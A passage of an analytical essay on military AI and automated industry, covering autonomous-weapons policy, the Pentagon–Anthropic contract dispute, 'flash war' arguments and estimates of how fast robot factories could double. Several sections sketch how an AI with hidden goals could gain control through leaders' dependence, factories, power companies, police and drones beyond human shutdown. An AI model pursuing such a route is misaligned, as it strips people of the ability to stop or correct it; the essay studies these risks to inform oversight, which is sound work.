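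| AI targeting software | Finds and ranks possible targets | Whether to approve a strike |
| Warship missile defense in automatic mode | Detects, selects and shoots down incoming missiles | When to switch the mode on |
| US nuclear forces | Detect and track missiles | Whether an attack is real, whether to respond, and launch |

### American and Chinese rules

US policy does not require a human "in the loop" for every lethal strike, as Paul Scharre explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast, although many people assume it does. Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. Senior officers often talk about keeping humans in the loop, but the directive requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

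The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The 2023 version allows such weapons but requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before use. It exempts some defensive systems that a person supervises, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent military need. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because there is no agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons."

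In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then put offensive and defensive drones under a single manager who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer and with some of the powers of a separate military service. His reason was that war is changing faster than the Pentagon can buy equipment (Oliverio, 2026). Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

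American purchases still lag far behind this ambition. The Replicator program, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years but reportedly delivered only hundreds in that time. The separate Drone Dominance Program, with a budget of about $1 billion, aims to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027, as many as Ukraine makes in a few weeks at the rate Zelensky gives.

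China has told the UN that weapon systems must remain under human control, and it supports a ban on some autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper it listed the features of an unacceptable weapon, including that no human intervenes at any point in its operation and that it cannot be stopped once started. Under that definition, China could build a drone that chose its own targets, as long as someone could switch it off. Its armed forces are also pursuing "intelligentization", the integration of AI throughout military operations. RAND (2026) calls this a top priority of Xi Jinping and part of a plan to match or surpass the US military by mid-century.

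### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the private company that makes the Claude models, tried to impose a stricter rule than the directive. It had supplied the models to the Pentagon for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, under contracts that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense but considered today's AI too unreliable to control them.

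Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier could forbid such weapons. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, and OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic.

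The courts have so far disagreed. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views. At a hearing in the case, government lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. Its majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.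 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

The government has a reasonable point about authority, since voters did not elect Anthropic and a commander needs to know that equipment will work in battle. But a soldier's ability to refuse an order is also a safeguard, as research on AI-enabled coups has emphasized, and a contract that allows any lawful use leaves less room for an AI to refuse. The lawyers' argument about opacity also creates a problem for the Pentagon. If it cannot evaluate a model well enough to rule out sabotage by the supplier, it cannot easily rule out hidden goals in the model either, and changing suppliers would not solve that.

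### Why armies delegate strikes but not nuclear launch

Governments have been far more willing to automate conventional force than nuclear launch, mostly for practical reasons. A president might have to decide on a nuclear launch once, and no president has ever done so in response to an attack. No one person could decide how to use each of the 27,000 drones that Ukraine says it makes on an average day.

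Mistakes also have very different consequences for drones and nuclear weapons. When a small drone fails, its owner loses perhaps a few hundred dollars, and its crew can try new software the next morning. An army learns from thousands of such trials which tasks it can safely automate. Nuclear forces get no such practice, and one mistake could kill millions of people. Scharre describes the designers' problem as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work after a valid order and never without one. Automation that made a launch more certain after a valid order could also make a launch without one more likely.

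Submarines that can retaliate after an attack also make a slow decision less dangerous for a nuclear state. A drone crew that hesitates may lose its target or be killed. Governments' restraint over nuclear launch is therefore a poor guide to what they will do with other weapons. They could have sound military reasons both to keep every nuclear pledge and to automate almost everything else.

### Scharre's argument about combat too fast for people

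Scharre thinks that competition could eventually push humans out of conventional combat altogether. He first points out that armies divide soldiers into squads, platoons and companies because no commander can direct 10,000 people individually. He compares the problem to a soccer match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which would have to be organized completely differently. But software could direct each machine in a swarm of thousands and change the plan as the enemy moved.

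If one side's swarm reacts in seconds, the other side cannot wait for a human to approve each response, so it has to automate too, even if it distrusts the software. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asking how the United States would respond if competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions but made them faster. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a "battlefield singularity". Others call the result hyperwar, and Big Think published an extract on the subject from one of Scharre's books as *Hyperwar*.

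People would still set goals and limits, but they could not intervene in particular fights. Scharre worries most about how such a war would end. Automated trading has caused flash crashes, in which algorithms react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading during a crash, but no equivalent authority could halt fighting between two armies. A "flash war" could therefore escalate before either government understood what had started it.

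Warships have had automatic missile defenses since the 1980s, because crews cannot react to several incoming missiles at once. Scharre expects machine control to spread beyond this narrow use. He notes that the existing systems have rarely been used in their automatic modes, and that Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

The war in Ukraine only partly supports his argument. People still steer most of the drones, and jamming and a shortage of pilots have encouraged automation more than a race to make decisions faster has. The war in the air is closer to what he describes. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) describe in *A war of drones* how Russia added jet-powered drones to its attacks in 2026 while Ukraine developed interceptor drones, some of which cost under $2,000. Faster attack drones give an interceptor's pilot less time to aim, which makes automatic guidance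 more attractive.

Scharre also thinks the change may take several decades, that armies can choose how to automate, and that human judgment will remain valuable. His argument is stronger for machines exchanging fire than for decisions about whether to start a war, which do not have to be made in seconds. But leaders who could no longer follow the fighting would depend on software to know what their own forces were doing. That dependence would give an AI system with its own goals a good opportunity to pursue them.

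### Numbers against quality

Whether automated forces could give anyone decisive power depends on how much AI changes the outcome of battles. RAND's January 2026 report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* divides the problem into quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense.

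The affirmative case is clearest for quantity. AI could replace scarce pilots, so an army could use far more machines. In an example that ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* takes from the report, 950 cheap drones defeat 300 better jets. The underlying mathematics dates from the First World War, when the engineer Frederick Lanchester modeled battles in which every unit can fire at every enemy. In the best-known version, a side's fighting strength is

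effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

The drones outnumber the jets by about 3.17 to one. Since 3.17² is about 10, each jet would have to be more than 10 times as effective as a drone for the jets to win. If each jet were only five times as effective, then under the model, about 670 drones would still be flying when the last jet was shot down.

The model leaves out a great deal, including that jets can attack from beyond the drones' range, retreat, or bomb the drones' launch sites. It also assumes that 950 drones can reach the battle together, which requires fuel, airfields and working communications.

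RAND's advice on the other competitions is less favorable to the idea of an all-seeing, centrally directed force. It recommends that the US military keep mission command, in which senior officers set goals and subordinates decide how to reach them, and that it also use AI for deception. Decoys and false data could offset some of the advantage that AI gives to the searching side. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was more skeptical, and in 2024 judged AI unlikely to fundamentally reshape military affairs. It compared AI with earlier revolutions in warfare, which had required new organizations and ways of fighting as well as new technology. CSET's judgment now looks less secure, because drones have since transformed the front in Ukraine and the Pentagon has created a command for autonomous warfare. But most of those drones have succeeded because they are cheap and numerous,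 with AI as a useful addition.

### Taking and holding territory

Drones have been better at stopping armies than at replacing them. They can watch and attack anything that moves within many kilometers of the front, so soldiers advance on foot in groups of two or three, and tanks rarely survive in the open. In 2025 Russia captured less than 1% of Ukraine's territory and suffered hundreds of thousands of casualties. It took most of that ground by sending in infantry.

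There are early exceptions. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade reported that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that unmanned systems had taken a Russian position without any infantry. Another Ukrainian unit said that an armed ground robot had held a position for 45 days, though it had to return every couple of days so that soldiers could recharge, reload and maintain it. Each of these actions involved a single position, and the reports all come from the Ukrainian side. According to Thomas, Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots".

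Occupying a town would be much harder. Soldiers search houses, run checkpoints, guard prisoners and deal with residents who may be hostile or just frightened. No army has used machines to govern a population, though an AI that already had the cooperation of local officials and police might not need machines for that.

Each drone unit depends on people who prepare batteries and explosives, repair damaged machines, drive supplies forward and rewrite software when the enemy changes frequencies. Russia and Ukraine hunt each other's drone crews because a trained crew is harder to replace than a drone. Both countries rely heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, so a Chinese export ban could reduce their drone output within months.

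The computers that run military AI are vulnerable too. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, and in October a third data center belonging to the Russian company Yandex shut down after a reported drone attack. People who still controlled some drones could attack an AI's hardware in the same way, without nuclear weapons. To survive such attacks, an AI would need air defenses, spare data centers and factories that could replace equipment faster than people could destroy it.

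## How fast AI-run factories could build a decisive force

An AI's factories would have to run with little human help and multiply quickly to replace equipment faster than people could destroy it. Nobody has built an industry like that, so estimates of its speed are based on arithmetic and past build-ups. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made one of the first attempts at an estimate in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough note. The "explosion" is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories.

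### Human workers first

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master office work before physical work, partly because far more data exists on how people do office tasks. For a while there would be plenty of capable AI but few capable robots, so AI would direct human workers, watching through phone cameras and telling each person what to do next.

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI could raise output roughly tenfold by combining three gains. Good advice could make the average worker about twice as productive. Better planning could make firms about three times as productive, matching today's best firms. The number of people doing manual work might also double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplied together, these gains would come to about twelvefold (2 × 3 × 2), close to the paper's rough estimate. According to a summary of the paper, the increase is expected within a few years.

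The factor of three looks too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports from American data that a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. He thinks AI could close only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants. If better organization added 20% to output instead of tripling it, the total gain would be about fivefold. Even that assumes former office workers would agree to take factory jobs.

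People would still do the physical work at this stage, so they could halt the build-up by staying at home. They would lose that power once robots could do every job involved in making robots. A network of mines, power stations and factories would together produce everything in the network, without any single robot needing to copy itself.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

The doubling time is how long it takes the number of robots to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate it in two ways, assuming today's machinery and unlimited cheap AI to control that machinery.

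One method compares the value of factories with what they produce. If a $1 billion factory makes $1 billion worth of new equipment a year, the stock of equipment can double in a year. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

The note gives both figures in billions, which is far too low for American industry, but the ratio is the same. Its summary table also prints the formula upside down. The calculation leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but Davidson and Hadshar expect this to matter less than the gain from running factories day and night. They also expect AI management to shorten the time by a factor of two to four, from about two years to a year or less.

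The other method asks how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the usual productivity would do $240,000 of work. Humanoid robots cost about $100,000:

100,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. The $100,000 price includes only a small charge for the factory, because the maker can spread the cost of the building over perhaps ten years. If the robots had to double within two years and build their own factories, that charge would be about five times higher. A new factory also takes a year or two to build, but doubling in five months would require building factories in weeks. Accounting for both factors raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI engineers and managers might then lower it to a year or less.

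*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar payback calculation, assuming $250,000 of work a year. It treats a doubling time of months as a soft lower bound on growth because outside investors could also pay for robots. But more investment would not shorten physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

Binder's method is more thorough. He uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other, and adds the machinery and buildings that each industry needs. From these he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if robots replaced workers and nothing else changed. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, he allows for robots, computers, poorer ores and construction delays, and gets growth of 0.59 a year:

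ln 2 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1.2 years

He estimates about 2.2 years if people consume part of the output. His agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is not fully independent, since they credit him and a colleague with suggesting their factory method. But a calculation covering about 400 industries is much harder to get wrong by accident than a single division.

### How far growth could speed up

Manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. If robots became half as expensive to make, the same factories could produce twice as many, and the doubling time would halve. According to Davidson and Hadshar, costs halve after production doubles 1 to 2.5 times for hardware, 2 to 10 times for energy, and about 3 times for the economy as a whole. Computer chips are a famous exception, at about 0.2 doublings. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of one to five doublings.

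Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast machines could double. Some bacteria double within hours, but they are too simple to rebuild an industrial economy. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. They conclude that machines might eventually double in days or weeks, perhaps with nanotechnology (machines that build on a very small scale). However, animals get their food from an existing ecosystem, whereas an industrial economy has to build its own heavy equipment, such as steel mills, in order to double. The comparison shows that complicated things can be copied quickly, but it is weak evidence about when engineers could do it.

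### From 100,000 robots to 100 million

A simple example shows how much depends on learning. Suppose the world starts with 100,000 capable robots, close to the number of humanoids companies have built so far, and needs 100 million. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

If each doubling takes a year, the build-up takes ten years. If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, it takes

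(3 × 1) + (3 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.25) + (1 × 0.125) ≈ 5.4 years

| Doublings completed | Robots | Years, constant doubling time | Years, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6.4 million | 6 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 51 million | 9 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 102 million | 10 | 5.4 |

If learning is slower, so that the doubling time halves only after five doublings, the build-up takes 7.5 years. If the first doubling takes two years instead of one, all the times in the table are twice as long.

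A hundred million robots working around the clock would put in about as many hours as 400 million full-time workers. In the learning case, the world would have fewer than a million robots after three years and would reach a hundred million in less than two and a half more years. The formula gives infinitely many robots by the end of year six, so some physical limit would have to slow the growth before then.

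### Today's robots and wartime factories

Industry is growing far more slowly than that today. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. At that rate, the number of robots would double in about eight years. Most of them are arms that repeat a programmed movement.

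Humanoid robot shipments are growing much faster, from a tiny base. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports a count of nearly 25,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up 432% in a year. At that rate, shipments double about every five months. Other counts differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) includes a count of 19,100, while a Chinese industry official quoted in Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) claimed more than 40,000 for China alone.

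In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) doubt that the humanoid trend is a reliable guide. Most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière therefore look at what happened when governments suddenly needed far more of a product. The table gives their figures and the resulting doubling times.

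| Product | Yearly growth in output before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 time | 4.65 times | 5 months |
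| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 time | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Without any AI, human managers and workers have kept single industries doubling every year or faster. Car makers switched to making military vehicles, and the government directed materials to them. Even so, building the rubber industry from almost nothing took four years.

The wartime cases are weaker evidence about how fast an entire economy can grow, because a tank program can take steel, electricity and workers from the rest of the country, but an economy doubling as a whole has nowhere else to take them from.

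Denain and Rivière imagine a sudden surge in demand for humanoid robots at the end of 2027. They think that three years later the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. In *AI 2027*, the zones are making a million a month two years earlier than that, which looks too fast unless superintelligence changes how factories work. Denain and Rivière don't account for that possibility or for robots that build robots.

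### Shortages that could slow the build-up

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models how today's economy, which makes many restaurant meals but few machine tools, would shift toward industrial production after full automation. He keeps people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production could double within months because they start small. Energy, the slowest of the important sectors to grow, could not double in the first two years, and would take four or five years under plausible assumptions about saving and construction. Its next doubling would take about half as long. In his model, there are 20 million robots by around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth.

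Minerals are a relatively small obstacle. Copper ore mined today averages about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would mine ore of about 0.25% and need twice as much equipment per ton of copper. But mining is a small part of the economy, and aluminum can replace copper in most wiring. An aluminum cable must be thicker to carry the same current, but it weighs about half as much.

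Oil is a harder limit, because about 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable and growing the economy fivefold with today's methods would need at least 2,500 billion. Solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants could replace oil, but Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that, at current costs, switching to them would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

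Readers of Part 1 disagreed with Binder about chips. One thought advanced chip production might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and new plants take so long to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that planners could offset long construction times by starting more plants at once. He added that he had not studied the question in detail. His reply is not fully convincing, since a shortage of even a cheap part can stop production if only one or two companies know how to make the equipment for it.

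Robots have a similar problem with reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. According to Denain and Rivière, current world output would supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if no other industry bought any. They think that in a surge, suppliers could increase output 10 to 30 times by 2030, because reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do.

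China can build a factory in 6 to 9 months. Most Western countries need two years or more, although American firms can convert a car plant in 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Construction time matters more as growth gets faster. In Part 3, Binder estimates that an economy redesigned for robots could double every four to eight months, and he gives a simple model of why delays then become so costly. If k is the growth rate with no delays and L is the time between making equipment and using it, the actual growth rate g satisfies

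g × e^(gL) = k

With an efficiency k of 1 a year and a delay of half a year, the growth rate g is about 0.70 a year. If better machinery doubles k, g rises by only about 60%, to about 1.13, because new equipment still sits idle for six months before it can make anything.

### Economists and engineers who expect slower growth

Many economists expect far less from AI. Jones and Tonetti compare production to a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest links. If computers do most of a job instantly but a person must still do the rest, output depends on the person. In their projection, automation speeds up growth slowly, leaving output 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060. They warn that the numbers are preliminary and that they used ChatGPT to estimate the rate of automation.

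Binder's reply to the weak-links argument is that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That works for tasks most people can learn, but it would not work if the remaining task were repairing chip-making machines, which few people can do.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether automation will be complete. Binder assumes that it will be and calculates what follows, while Jones and Tonetti extend a historical pattern in which people always had something left to do. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their later productivity growth.

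*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, takes a position between the two. It accepts that AI will speed up science and technology but expects growth far below the explosive forecasts. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. That comment is fair, because economies rarely grow at their maximum rate.

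The engineering objection is that better AI may not be enough to produce good robots. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* criticizes stories about fast takeoffs for having superintelligence "solve robotics" without specifying which problems it must solve. Binder answers that people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the 1940s, first to handle radioactive material and later to perform surgery, so the hardware already works when a good enough mind controls it. His examples are persuasive for slow, careful work with expensive equipment, but less so for a cheap robotic hand that has to last for years in a foundry.

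Public opposition could also slow the build-up. People near a proposed mine or power station can object, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that factories need planning approval. Binder expects regulation to slow the build-up but doubts that it would stop it, since a state that banned the robots would see its neighbors get rich. Critch described the same competition in his production-web stories. Binder's argument assumes that governments could not agree on a common limit, even with several years to negotiate one.

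### Outgrowing everyone else

If all this growth happened in one country, that country might gain decisive power without attacking anyone. Suppose two countries follow the same path of accelerating growth, and one starts out 50% larger. At today's growth of about 3% a year, the smaller country is 14 years behind. If it stays 14 years behind as growth speeds up to a doubling every two years, the larger country ends up seven doublings ahead, with 128 times the smaller one's output.

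The calculation assumes that the countries neither trade nor copy each other, and both assumptions are doubtful. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or an alliance would probably need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest.

Followers can also copy the leader's machines. A foreign company can buy a robot and take it apart, and American AI firms would want to sell their services to German factories, so many of the new machines would stand on German soil. Followers would also have AI, perhaps six months out of date, to help them understand the designs. Human engineers alone might need a year to understand a design that AI had already replaced. The importance of a six-month lead depends on how fast output doubles. The lead would mean about 40% more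 production if output doubled every year, and 64 times as much production if it doubled every month.

A single company would find it much harder to overtake everyone else. The world has roughly $400 trillion of physical capital, so a company that started with $1 trillion would need about nine doublings to pull ahead. If its rivals caught up in AI after nine months, it would have to double its capital every month, but estimates put the first doubling at about a year.

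An AI seeking control would not need any one country or company to win this race. If copies of one system, or cooperating systems, ran factories in several countries, trade and copying between those countries would spread the AI's power instead of limiting it. A country's output is also a poor predictor of whether it can force a nuclear-armed state to obey, as North Korea shows.

### Who owns the factories and who can stop them

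The country that leads in AI may not have the most robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total. The United States came second with about 38,500, according to Li's *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场* (2026). An American AI trying to build quickly would need Chinese suppliers, or several years to replace them.

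Legal ownership would give people some control at first. Shareholders could dismiss the managers who relied on AI, a government could seize a plant, and a power company could disconnect it. Each of these actions requires someone to carry it out. If AI also ran the power company and the police, an owner might have no way to stop their own factory.

Strikes would also stop working once an AI's factories had no human workers. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect citizens to lose influence once a state no longer needs their work.

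Switching off the factories would become more disruptive every year, because a city could do without robot-made goods at first but not after its older factories had closed. The best time to test whether people could still shut down an automated plant would be early, when a failed test would lose only a day's production.

### How much warning there would be

On these estimates, governments would have years of warning, unless AI first invents much faster ways to build. In Binder's model, energy production takes at least two years to double, and more likely four or five. New power stations, mines and robot factories are hard to hide, and a rival with nuclear weapons would have time to threaten or attack before the build-up was finished. But governments might mistake the build-up for an ordinary economic boom.

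People would have much less warning of an AI acquiring weapons than of it building a self-sufficient economy. Drones don't need special factories, and Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16 million of them in 2025. They think that after a surge in demand at the end of 2027, the world could be making 100 to 200 million a year by the end of 2030, with human workers in charge. An AI that controlled a large share of those drones would have a formidable force well before it could do without people for repairs, parts and electricity.

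Small differences in timing would also matter more than they do today. Binder calculates that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives four times the production. At that rate, a government that spent two years deciding whether a boom was dangerous would face an industrial base four times its original size.
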